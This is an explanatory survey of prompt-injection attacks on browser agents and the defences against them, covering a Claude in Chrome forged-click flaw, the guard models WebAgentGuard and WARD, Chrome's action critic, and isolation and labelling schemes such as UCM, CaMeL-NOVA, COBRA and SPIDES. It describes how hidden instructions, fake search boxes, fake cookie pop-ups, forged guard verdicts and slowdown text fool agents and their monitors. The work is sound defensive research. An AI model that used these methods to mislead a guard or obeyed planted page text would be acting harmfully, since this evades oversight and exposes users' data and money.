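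Under the default settings at the time, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the task ran immediately, and Manifold rated the severity 9.6. The press accounts describe how an attacker could start the tasks, but not how the contents of an inbox would then reach the attacker.

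A second weakness was that the side panel did not ask the user before accepting, from its own internal address, the setting that lets Claude skip its permission checks. An outsider could not exploit this directly, because only the extension could create such an address, but another flaw might one day make it possible.

Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said the report on ClaudeBleed already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second problem as informative, saying the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

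Both answers are understandable, since companies often merge reports that share a cause, and the second weakness was not an attack by itself. But the first answer was less convincing by July. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had marked the internal report meant to cover the fix as resolved before June 9, yet the relevant code had not changed in version 1.0.80, released on July 7. The outlet unpacked that version, confirmed that it still had both weaknesses, and found no patch as of July 14. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that the researcher, Ax Sharma, believed one more line of code would have stopped the forged clicks.

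This attack would still work even if the claim that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection is correct. Manifold reproduced it with Opus, Sonnet and Fable because the fault was in the extension, not the model. The forged click starts a task that Anthropic wrote, so a probe has no malicious text to find. The action classifier compares Claude's actions with the user's request, but here the actions match a request the user never made. Anthropic's browser tests measure attacks hidden in content the agent reads, so their success rates do not cover this kind of failure.

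The University of Washington researchers had warned against Claude in Chrome because it can run code on any website, another risk that lies outside the model. Better training would not remove that ability or verify a click.

Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in the newer side panel. In July, a user with the default settings had a last chance to refuse a task they had not requested. If forged clicks still work in the new panel, the classifier now decides whether to block such a task, and it has no evident way to detect that the user never clicked.

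## Separate models that screen web pages for attacks

Anthropic's probes scan web content before Claude acts on it, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Two academic guard models, WebAgentGuard (April 2026) and WARD (May 2026), do similar work, and their designers have published the training methods and code. The two teams share members and are based mainly at the National University of Singapore. The results below for both models come from the designers' own tests.

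### How a guard works beside an agent

At every step, the harness gives the guard the user's task, a screenshot and a simplified copy of the page's code. While the agent chooses its next action, the guard checks for content meant to redirect the agent. WebAgentGuard outputs its reasoning, followed by "positive" or "negative". WARD also outputs the attacker's apparent goal and whether the attack is in the code, the screenshot or both.

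The harness holds the agent's action until the guard's verdict arrives. If the guard finds no attack, the action goes ahead. If it raises an alarm, the harness in WebAgentGuard's design asks the user whether to approve the action or end the task. The guard adds no delay if it finishes before the agent does.

The guard and the agent can run at the same time because the guard checks the page rather than the agent's actions. But the guard also flags attacks the agent would have ignored, and it misses mistakes the agent makes on harmless pages, which checking the agent's actions might catch.

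A separate guard makes sense because a model working on a task may follow an attack it would otherwise recognise. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same pages, once as agents and once as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page when its only job was to classify it. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-4o operated a phone.

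### WebAgentGuard

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the guard in *WebAgentGuard* entirely on invented websites. GPT-5 wrote pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, and a matching user task for each page. The researchers made hostile versions by inserting instructions from Stanford Alpaca, a public dataset for training language models, at random places. The guard therefore mostly learned to spot instructions that did not belong on the page.

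The guard is a version of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes in text and images, with either 4 billion or 8 billion parameters. Training used 5,375 examples in two stages. The first stage trained the model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, and the second used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts in the required format. On VPI-Bench, a set of attacks placed in visible parts of web pages, the first stage raised the larger model's detection rate from 42.2% to 84.3%, and the second raised it to 87.6%.

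Chen and colleagues compared WebAgentGuard with three OpenAI models, four open models and four existing guards designed mainly to catch jailbreaks. On 500 hostile and 500 clean pages, the larger version of WebAgentGuard detected 98.4% of attacks with no false alarms. GPT-4.1 also raised no false alarms but detected 49.8% of attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 detected 93.4% but flagged about 81% of the clean pages. WebAgentGuard had an advantage because GPT-5 had written the test pages in the same way as the training pages.

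A test with pop-up attacks on popular real websites was harder. The larger WebAgentGuard detected 90.2% of the attacks, but its published scores imply false alarms on about 8% of the clean pages. GPT-4.1 detected 80.1% and raised no false alarms. GPT-4.1 also detected 97.4% of the invisible form fields from Liao and colleagues' experiment, while the larger WebAgentGuard detected 93.7%.

The researchers also ran WebAgentGuard alongside two agents on VPI-Bench's shopping, hotel-booking and news pages. Without a guard, 84.2% to 96.5% of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded, depending on the site. With either version of WebAgentGuard, at most 1.8% succeeded. The paper leaves out the benchmark's messaging and email pages, where text from strangers is most common. The WARD paper later reported that 7.7% to 13.3% of attacks on those pages still succeeded with the larger version of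 WebAgentGuard.

Depending on its size, the guard took 2.15 or 3.24 seconds per page, while the agents took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds to choose an action. The guard slightly reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed on WebArena, a set of copied websites for testing agents. The loss was greater for shopping tasks than for map tasks, because shopping tasks have more steps that a false alarm can interrupt. Agents recovered part of the loss when a simulated user confirmed that a flagged page was safe, but a real user might not know whether it is.

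In two failures the researchers examined, the guard initially detected the planted instructions but lost track of them during its reasoning and classified the page as clean.

### WARD's two sources of pages

*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger training set of about 177,600 examples, roughly half of them hostile, with pages from two sources.

One source was the most visited websites in 21 categories. The researchers had an agent carry out everyday tasks on them, recording the code and a screenshot at each step. They then added attacks to the recordings, in places such as pop-ups, banners, chat windows and footers.

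The other source was a set of imitation email, messaging, shopping, social media and collaboration platforms. The researchers put the attacks in these platforms' messages, comments and product descriptions, where strangers can normally write.

For each hostile example, the researchers also made a clean one with harmless text in the same kind of place, so that WARD would not learn to flag every pop-up. A small version trained on both imitation platforms and real websites detected at least 98.7% of attacks in each of five test sets. When trained only on the imitation platforms, it detected 81.2% of attacks in a separate pop-up test, and when trained only on real websites, it detected 76.5% of the attacks in VPI-Bench.

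WARD is based on Qwen3.5 and comes in two versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. The larger version is half the size of the smaller WebAgentGuard model.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

To prepare WARD for attacks unlike those in its training set, Cao and colleagues added a stage in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash attacked it repeatedly. For each page, Gemini received a harmful goal and had up to five attempts to plant text that would advance that goal without WARD detecting it. Gemini also received WARD's reasoning and a record of what had worked or failed on the same site.

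Gemini also acted as a validator, rejecting attacks that were too weak to sway an agent. Without this step, harmless text could have counted as a successful attack when the guard let it through. The researchers trained WARD on the attacks that passed the validator and fooled it. WARD earned the full reward for a correct verdict and location, and half for a correct verdict alone. The process ran for three rounds, each against the updated guard. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attacking model received no training and improved only through its record of earlier attempts.

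The researchers then gave the attacker up to ten attempts per case on new websites. Before this stage of training, the attacker got past the smaller WARD model in 28.8% of cases and the larger one in 21.9%. Afterwards, the rates were 5.6% and 3.1%. The improvement may be partly specific to Gemini, which was the attacker in both training and testing.

A second test used a different attacker, GPT-5.1, and 1,700 text samples for tasks such as summarising documents and writing code. About 3% of attacks got past WARD, compared with 92% for Prompt Guard. Cao and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test. WARD was trained on web pages, so it may have stopped these attacks by flagging unfamiliar documents in general, including harmless ones.

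### Results on web pages

Cao and colleagues compared WARD with 25 other systems. The table shows their results for both guards on their own 1,500 hostile and 1,500 clean test pages, and on WebArena's harmless tasks, which an agent using GPT-4o carried out. The false-alarm rates on the test pages were calculated from the published scores.

| | WebAgentGuard 4B | WebAgentGuard 8B | WARD 0.8B | WARD 2B |
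|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected on test pages (%) | 78.4 | 85.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| False alarms on clean test pages (%) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| False alarms on WebArena steps (%) | 7.2 | 13.1 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WebArena tasks lost (%) | 5.9 | 7.9 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Seconds per WebArena page | 8.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the general models on the test pages, detected 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean pages. WARD was not trained on the test websites, but the same process produced the attacks in both the training and test pages.

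WARD also detected every attack in four other collections. Three of these contain only attacks, so they cannot measure false alarms. The fourth, a set of pop-ups, includes 2,682 clean pages, of which the smaller WARD model wrongly flagged one. When WARD ran beside agents on VPI-Bench, no attack succeeded, even on the messaging and email pages.

WebAgentGuard's false-alarm rate depended heavily on the pages. The larger version wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean test pages but 13.1% of the steps in WebArena, where tasks averaged about 9.5 steps. If false alarms were independent, about three-quarters of tasks would contain at least one at that rate, compared with about 2% of tasks at WARD's rate. The share of tasks lost was much lower than three-quarters, probably because alarms cluster on certain pages and the agent would have failed many of the interrupted tasks anyway.

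WebAgentGuard was also about three to four times slower here than in its designers' own test, and neither paper explains the difference. It was slower than the GPT-4o agent, which took 4.8 seconds per step.

### A helpful box with false results

One attack that WARD failed to detect contained no obvious command. The user wanted the first ten used city bikes in Berlin for under €200 on Kleinanzeigen, a German classified-ads site. The attacker added what looked like the site's own search helper, with ten invented listings in the format the user had requested. An agent that trusted the fake helper could have returned those listings without searching.

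Cao and colleagues admit that a stricter guard would also flag more of the genuine recommendation boxes that websites use. *WAInjectBench*, an earlier evaluation, found a similar limit in other detectors. Some recognised explicit instructions but mostly failed when an attack contained none, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). WARD may also miss attacks that change a page's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Its designers consider these attacks less practical because the attacker needs access to the agent's model or a similar one and must tune the changes for each page.

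### One real alarm in a hundred

When attacks are rare, even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a guard detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Out of a million pages, 100 are hostile, and the guard detects 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pages, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

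Better detection would hardly change this, since catching every attack would add only one real alarm. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At WARD's false-alarm rate of 0.26% on WebArena, about one alarm in 27 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the guard could wrongly flag only about one clean page in 10,000.

At the 1% rate, a user whose agent opens 100 pages a day would see about one false alarm a day, but a correct alarm only about once every hundred days. By then, the user may well approve flagged pages without reading the warning. People in Yan's experiment also often approved flagged actions. A guard that ends the task after each alarm avoids this problem but loses useful work. Warning the agent, as Anthropic's probes do, makes a false alarm less disruptive but relies more on the agent's judgement.

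The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the true rate is unknown. Chen and colleagues' *BrowseSafe++* offers some evidence from real browsing. The team, which includes researchers at Perplexity, collected about 1.09 million different pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, each flagged by a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. Three AI models then voted on whether the pages contained an injection, and confirmed only 58,036 (5.3%). The researchers had deliberately added pages that matched only the phrase list, so not all of the other 94.7% would have been false alarms in ordinary use. Still, most of the flagged pages turned out not to be attacks.

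The collection also shows that people are already planting injections on real websites, but it doesn't show how many have harmed anyone. Most of the injections were weak, and when the researchers replayed a sample against seven agents, the original attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After another model revised them up to 63 times, they succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.4% against Kimi K2.

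More capable general models still trade off missed attacks against false alarms. On the benchmark's HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4.0%, but its scores imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages and missed about 2% of attacks. It was less accurate when it read the same pages as plain text with simple formatting, and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4%.

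### Detectors outside their designers' tests

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 text detectors built by others. WebAgentGuard and WARD were not among them, but the results are a reason to be careful with the scores that designers report for their own detectors. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark but only 2.1% in another, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. Its training data included 1,116 examples from the first benchmark.

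Training on an attack's wording did not help much either. In a third benchmark, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with attacks that were not in it. Training on the kind of material being screened, such as the records that an agent's tools return, mattered more. WARD's training on both real pages and strangers' messages follows the same logic.

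False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that often flagged clean material in one agent benchmark usually did so in the other. False alarm rates on ordinary prose, however, were poor predictors of rates on the agent benchmarks. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean tool outputs in the AgentDojo benchmark, including a routine message confirming a new password. Because one alarm can stop a task, it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

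Liu advises buyers to count false alarms on their own agent's material, work out how many tasks those alarms would block, and compare detectors' detection rates at the same low false-alarm rate. Buyers should also check whether a detector was trained on the benchmark used to advertise it. Liu's tests did not include adaptive attackers, so real detection rates could be lower.

### Attacks on the guard itself

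A guard is also a language model and reads the same hostile page as the agent, so an attacker can plant text aimed at the guard too. WebAgentGuard tested this by adding a plain command to declare the page clean. Detection on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, apparently because the command itself looked like an attack, and the paper concluded that the guard was robust.

Cao and colleagues tried the subtler approach of adding text that imitated a completed verdict. When they put this text in the page's code, the larger WebAgentGuard model's detection rate on their test pages fell from 85.2% to 22.9%. Early versions of WARD were vulnerable too. The larger one detected only 17.3% of the attacks in VPI-Bench when the false verdict was in both the code and the screenshot.

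WARD treats any text aimed at the guard as evidence of an attack, since there is no reason for an ordinary web page to contain it. The researchers trained it on 10,500 hostile pages that also contained such text and an equal number of clean pages. After this training, both versions of WARD detected every attack in all five test sets, wherever the false verdict appeared. The tests used a single fixed text, whose wording was absent from the training data. The results show that WARD learned to resist this kind of manipulation, but they don't show that it is impossible to manipulate.

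An attacker can also disable a guard without changing its verdict. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that hostile content can make a reasoning guard take far longer than usual to reach a decision. The agent has to wait, and any other agents that share the guard may have to wait too.

A filter for prompt injections missed the hostile content because it read like ordinary safety analysis. More capable guard models did not solve the problem either, and could take even longer because they followed the misleading content more closely.

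If a screening model doesn't return a verdict within the time limit, the harness must either allow the action or block it. Zhou and colleagues tested both options on ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds. When the harness allowed actions after the limit, the agent submitted a payment without a completed safety check. When the harness blocked them, 34 of 55 actions failed and the agent completed three tasks instead of the usual five. A harness could perhaps let the agent scroll without a verdict but not pay, though the researchers tested only fixed rules.

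They did not test WebAgentGuard or WARD, both of which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In normal use, WARD's answers are about a third as long as WebAgentGuard's. Training a guard to give short answers may help, since one guard trained that way resisted the hostile text until the researchers also forced it to keep writing past its usual stopping point. Cao and colleagues did not report how quickly WARD responds when an attacker tries to slow it down.

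## Limits on where an agent may send data

A guard model can miss an attack or fail to answer in time. Some designers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes deceive an agent, and limit what a deceived agent can reach, send or buy.

These limits can be fixed rules or further judgements by a model. Because a model's judgements are probabilistic, it can approve an action in one run and refuse it in the next. A fixed rule always gives the same result, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, Atlas's rule against pressing Amazon's purchase button did not cover an order placed through Amazon's shopping assistant.

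### Chrome's critic and lists of sites

Google combines both kinds of limit in Chrome's Gemini agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the main model proposes. If the action does not serve the user's goal, the critic blocks it and the main model must plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

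The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so attackers can't use a hostile page to give it instructions directly, as they can with guard models that read the page. This also leaves the critic with less information for judging the action. It could veto a visit to a bank during a search for recipes, but if the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice, a payment of the wrong amount might look like part of the task.

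Chrome's design also limits which origins the agent can use in each task. Some are read-only, while the agent can both read and act on others. In a shopping task, it might read a recipe site and fill a basket on a supermarket's site. The browser does not send the model content from any other origin, such as an advertisement in an embedded frame. When the agent tries to open a new site, a variant of the critic decides whether the site is relevant.

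| Safeguard in Chrome's design | What decides |
|---|---|
| Choosing which origins suit the task | A model |
| Withholding content from all other origins | A fixed rule |
| Restricting addresses written by the model to known, public ones | A fixed rule |
| Asking the user before opening banking or medical sites | A fixed list |
| Keeping stored passwords away from the model | A fixed rule |
| Vetoing actions that do not serve the user's goal | A model |
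| Scanning pages for prompt injection | A model |
| Recognising purchases, messages and other steps that need approval | Largely a model |

The rule about addresses matters because a hijacked agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains it. The browser strictly enforces the limits on origins, but a model chooses which origins to allow, so a wrong choice could give the agent access to a site it should not use.

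Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. This may be why Chrome with Gemini could still read embedded pages from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Google was adjusting the safeguards in response to real use and had built more collections of attacks to test them.

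By August, Berschadski (2026) was telling business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome requires human approval before the agent takes any high-stakes action, such as making a payment or sending a mass email. Parker had earlier promised only that the agent would "try to pause". Berschadski does not explain whether Google had since replaced the model's judgement with a fixed rule. Companies can also apply their existing data-loss rules to the agent, so that it cannot export data the employee is not allowed to export.

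None of the three accounts gives an attack success rate or reports how often the agent gets access to an irrelevant site. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking these boundaries.

### Tools that websites offer to agents

Chrome is also testing the Web Model Context Protocol (WebMCP), which lets a website offer agents tools, such as a function for booking a seat. Google (2026) warned developers in June about two ways to attack an agent through these tools. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, which the agent reads before using the tool. A legitimate site's tool can also return text written by strangers, such as comments, that contains malicious instructions.

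Google tells developers that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. It recommends limiting the size of tools' responses, restricting the agent to relevant origins and asking the user for confirmation. Developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise. But the website also writes the description and labels, so a malicious site could label a tool read-only even if it changes the user's account.

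In a companion guide for websites, last updated in September, Google (2026) also provides labels for tools that return strangers' text or take serious actions. A fixed rule prevents other websites from using a site's tools unless the site names their origins, but the label for strangers' text is only a signal to the agent. Google's June guide lists respecting this label among the fixed guardrails, yet tells developers to implement it through the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow.

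### Models that read but cannot act

Another approach is to keep untrusted content away from the model that plans and acts. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, called this the privileged model and proposed that a second, quarantined model read the content instead. The quarantined model has no tools, so an attacker who deceives it cannot make it send an email or click a button.

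Web pages make this difficult because they mix strangers' comments with the site's own buttons, which an agent has to see. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, solve this by covering the untrusted parts of a page with placeholders such as "user comment" before the agent sees it. If the agent needs information from a covered part, it puts a question to a quarantined model. The agent specifies whether the answer should be true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list, and an order to visit another website does not fit any of these types.

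This system, known as UCM, largely preserved the agents' ability to finish tasks in a test of 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. The typical cost of a task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. On the software-development site GitLab, agents could not answer questions such as which new feature a user had requested, because the answer was free text. They could answer these questions when a user was able to approve the text before the agent read it.

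The restriction on answers stops instruction injection, in which planted text tells the agent what to do, but not data injection, in which the attacker supplies a false value that the task depends on. For example, when the agent asks whether a bug report is critical, an attacker who deceives the quarantined model can change the answer from "false" to "true". When the agent must choose among several items, a false answer can make it act on the attacker's item.

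### False data in a fixed plan

Data injection also works against an agent whose plan is fixed in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a desktop agent called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything on the screen can influence it. A separate vision model then answers the program's questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the program follows the matching branch, but nothing on the screen can add an action to the plan.

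The planner's programs have to cover situations it can't observe, so they averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. Isolation also made the agent fail many tasks it could otherwise complete. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. With isolation, it completed 31 of those at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own design. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that closes cookie pop-ups, so they drew a fake pop-up inside an advertisement. The vision model reported a cookie pop-up, the program clicked it as planned, and the agent landed on the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because false information makes the agent follow a branch that the plan already contains.

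Checking the page's code exposed the fake pop-up in simple image advertisements, but not in more flexible ones whose code the attacker could rewrite. A second vision model had trouble telling the fake banners from real ones without blocking useful work. It also missed an attack that slightly altered an advertisement's pixels.

The researchers distinguish control-flow integrity, which means that only planned actions can run, from data-flow security, which means that untrusted data cannot corrupt the values and choices inside the plan. CaMeL-NOVA provides only control-flow integrity. Its fixed plan gave almost no protection against false data in tests by Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. In 74 attack set-ups designed to exploit the weakness, attacks succeeded 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 times against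 an ordinary agent with no fixed plan.

The COBRA system attaches limits to each branch in advance, such as the sites it may contact and the values it may send. It checks outgoing web requests because a click's effect cannot be determined from the click alone. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and COBRA wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs.

COBRA's checks are fixed, but a model writes the limits from the user's request. In a test of 30 cases, the limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. All 14 attacks that misused a site the task needed got through until COBRA had a list of the site's operations and could limit those as well as access to the site itself.

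Under COBRA, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.8% of 361 desktop tasks within five attempts when it both planned the work and read the screen, compared with 51.0% as an ordinary agent.

### Labels and rules in SPIDES

Information-flow control can apply similar limits without fixing the whole plan in advance. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed such a system for browser agents in *SPIDES*.

SPIDES relies on the user to keep a list of trusted origins and to have accounts only on those. Zverev and colleagues assume that attackers can run their own websites, post text or images on a trusted site, or control an embedded frame such as an advertisement. They leave out attacks that break into the browser or the website itself. They also make the worst-case assumption that once the model has read anything from an attacker, the attacker decides what the model does next.

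A site's operator writes two labels into the page's code for each piece of content. The integrity label records whether the operator vouches for the content. The reader label lists who may receive it, which can be the user, particular origins or everyone. On a shop's page, the operator might mark the price as trusted and public, a customer's review as untrusted, and a saved card number as trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything from an origin outside the user's list as untrusted and public.

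The agent sees only a text snapshot of the page, an outline of its headings, buttons and paragraphs produced by the browser-automation tool Playwright. Playwright often merges several elements into one line, which could give a stranger's words a trusted label. Zverev and colleagues changed Playwright so that each stretch of text keeps its own label.

SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. The context starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides any text that would make this label stricter and shows the agent a placeholder such as "var_2" instead. The agent can ask a quarantined model to process the hidden text, but the answer is hidden too. The agent can also reveal the text, but the context then takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task, and only readers allowed to see both the old context and the revealed text may see the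 new context.

Before each action, SPIDES can check two conditions. An action is a *trusted action* if neither the context nor the action's input contains anything untrusted. It is a *permitted flow* if the receiving origin is an allowed reader of everything in both. The requirement depends on the action:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
| Typing text or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
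| Clicking, navigating or submitting, on an untrusted site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting, on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Running program code in the browser | Always blocked |

The requirement is stricter on trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, so a click could spend money or delete an account. The user has to approve any action that does not meet its requirement.

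SPIDES allows private data to move to a new site without approval as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. This lets the agent carry data between sites for a legitimate task, but SPIDES does not stop a model from sending data to the wrong place through its own mistake.

If the labels are right and the other assumptions hold, SPIDES guarantees four things regardless of the model:

- The agent's context contains no attacker-controlled or restricted text until the agent asks to reveal some.
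- Without the user's approval, actions that use an account depend only on trusted data.
- Data goes beyond its allowed readers only if nothing untrusted influenced the transfer or the user approved it.
- The quarantined model's answers can go only to another quarantined call, to the user, or to the agent through a reveal that changes the context's label.

### Paying an invoice from an email

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. The webmail site and the bank are both on the user's trusted list. The webmail operator has marked the email's text as untrusted and readable only by the user and the webmail site, because the plumber wrote it.

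The agent sees a placeholder in place of the email and asks the quarantined model for the amount. The answer is another placeholder. The agent can open the bank's payment page without approval because it has read nothing untrusted. To fill in the form, it has to reveal the amount, and its context then becomes untrusted and readable only by the user and the webmail site. The following rules now apply:

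| Next action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type the amount into the bank's form | Needs approval | The bank is not an allowed reader of the email |
| Click "Pay" | Needs approval | Untrusted text may have influenced the click |
| Type the email's text into a reply on the webmail site | Allowed | The webmail site is an allowed reader |
| Click "Send" on that reply | Needs approval | Untrusted text may have influenced the click |
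| Open a stranger's website with the email's text in the address | Needs approval | The stranger's site is not an allowed reader |

If the agent had revealed the amount before opening the bank's page, it would have needed approval for that step too.

Suppose an attacker wrote the email and planted an order in it to forward the user's inbox. The agent never reads the order while the text stays hidden. If the order reaches the agent through a reveal, the agent may try to obey, but it can't click "Send" without approval. A false amount is harder to catch. If the email asks for €9,400 when the plumber charged €940, no label shows the error. SPIDES requires the user to approve the transfer, but the user still has to notice the extra digit.

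If the amount for the same payment came from the billing page of an energy company on the trusted list, SPIDES would let the agent type it into the bank's form and click "Pay" without approval. SOPGuard would require approval for the typing because it moves data between origins. Chrome's agent is supposed to stop before any payment, whatever the source of the amount.

The agent could also pay without approval if the user had typed the amount into the request, because the researchers treated the request as trusted and public in their tests. This is convenient for paying an invoice, but if the request includes a driver's licence number, the agent could enter it on a phishing site. Users can avoid this risk by putting sensitive details in a separate document with its own list of allowed readers.

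### What SPIDES blocked and what it cost

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites that they built and labelled. It has 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. The planted text contains an instruction in 50 of the attacks and false data in the other six. The researchers used five models and ran every test five times.

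These attacks were harsher than ordinary tests because when a planted instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions. The success rates therefore measure how well the surrounding system contains a hijacked model, and depend little on the model's own resistance to planted instructions.

None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, largely because SOPGuard checks only transfers between origins. In one attack, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard did not intervene in any of the 25 runs, and SPIDES prevented the disclosure every time.

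UCM stopped every attack that used instructions, but 43.3% to 63.3% of the false-data attacks succeeded. Only six attacks used false data, so these percentages are rough, but they confirm the weakness that UCM's designers had described.

The result of zero for SPIDES depends on the user, as does SOPGuard's zero in its own tests. To test SPIDES, the researchers simulated a user who refused every request that an attacker had influenced.

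The next table shows the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed, calculated from the published rates for two groups of tasks.

| Model | No defence (%) | SOPGuard (%) | UCM (%) | SPIDES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 | 93 | 68 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88 | 86 | 43 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 66 | 58 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 90 | 56 | 82 |

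SPIDES lowered the scores of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES because Anthropic's safety classifiers sometimes stopped the unprotected agent when it read login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of these from the main model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 without a defence to $0.37–$1.42.

Zverev and colleagues also improved UCM by letting its quarantined model return free text that stayed hidden from the agent. This version blocked every attack too, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. Its agent could not reveal hidden text, even when the next step depended on it.

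### Missing and mistaken labels

MicroNet's labels were correct because the researchers wrote both the sites and the labels. On real websites, SPIDES would depend on operators to label their pages and keep the labels up to date. Zverev and colleagues compare this labelling to the accessibility information that many sites already provide.

SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so a forgotten label is dangerous. If an operator forgets to label a new comment section, the agent receives any instructions strangers post there as trusted text. A mistake in the user's list of trusted sites can do similar damage, because the operator of a wrongly trusted site can mark anything as trusted.

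Software could write missing labels. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify untrusted parts of pages from the structure of their code, with the text removed so that a planted instruction could not influence the result. Their figures imply that it missed about 11% of the untrusted kinds of element on GitLab, about 7% on Booking.com and none on Reddit. It also covered some trusted elements on all three sites, which would make an agent less useful. An attacker needs only one missed comment box, so these error rates are too high for a system meant to provide guarantees.

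Even correct labels can be too coarse, because SPIDES names websites as readers, not the people who use them. In webmail, the agent reaches a colleague and a stranger through the same origin, so the labels cannot show that only the colleague should receive a file. The approval needed for "Send" still protects the user if untrusted text has influenced the agent, but not if the agent picks the wrong recipient on its own.

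### Too many approvals

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard required fewer partly because it enforced weaker protections. When the researchers added enough approvals to the other defences to give the same protection, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with only a few approvals.

SPIDES also avoided some approval requests that the same-origin policy would trigger. In one task, the agent had to look up a speaker's regular price on another site to check a discount. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs and SPIDES in four.

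A user who gave the agent ten such tasks a day would still see about 18 requests. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 people said they read AI agents' approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 reports of problems with agents handling files involved automatic approval, and another 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the user was approving.

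Asking the user to approve a whole plan could reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems already do this, although most prompts in current products show only a single command. Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could inspect a fixed plan before it runs. But a plan for booking a flight can be 213 lines of code, which few people would read, so the software would need to summarise it briefly and accurately.

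### Screenshots and desktop programs

Zverev and colleagues designed SPIDES for agents that read text snapshots. The tested version left out file uploads and Playwright's tools for operating a page visually. A screenshot shows the site's buttons, strangers' comments and private data in one picture, with no labels to separate them. UCM covers the untrusted parts of a rendered page before the agent sees it, so a similar method might let SPIDES handle screenshots of websites.

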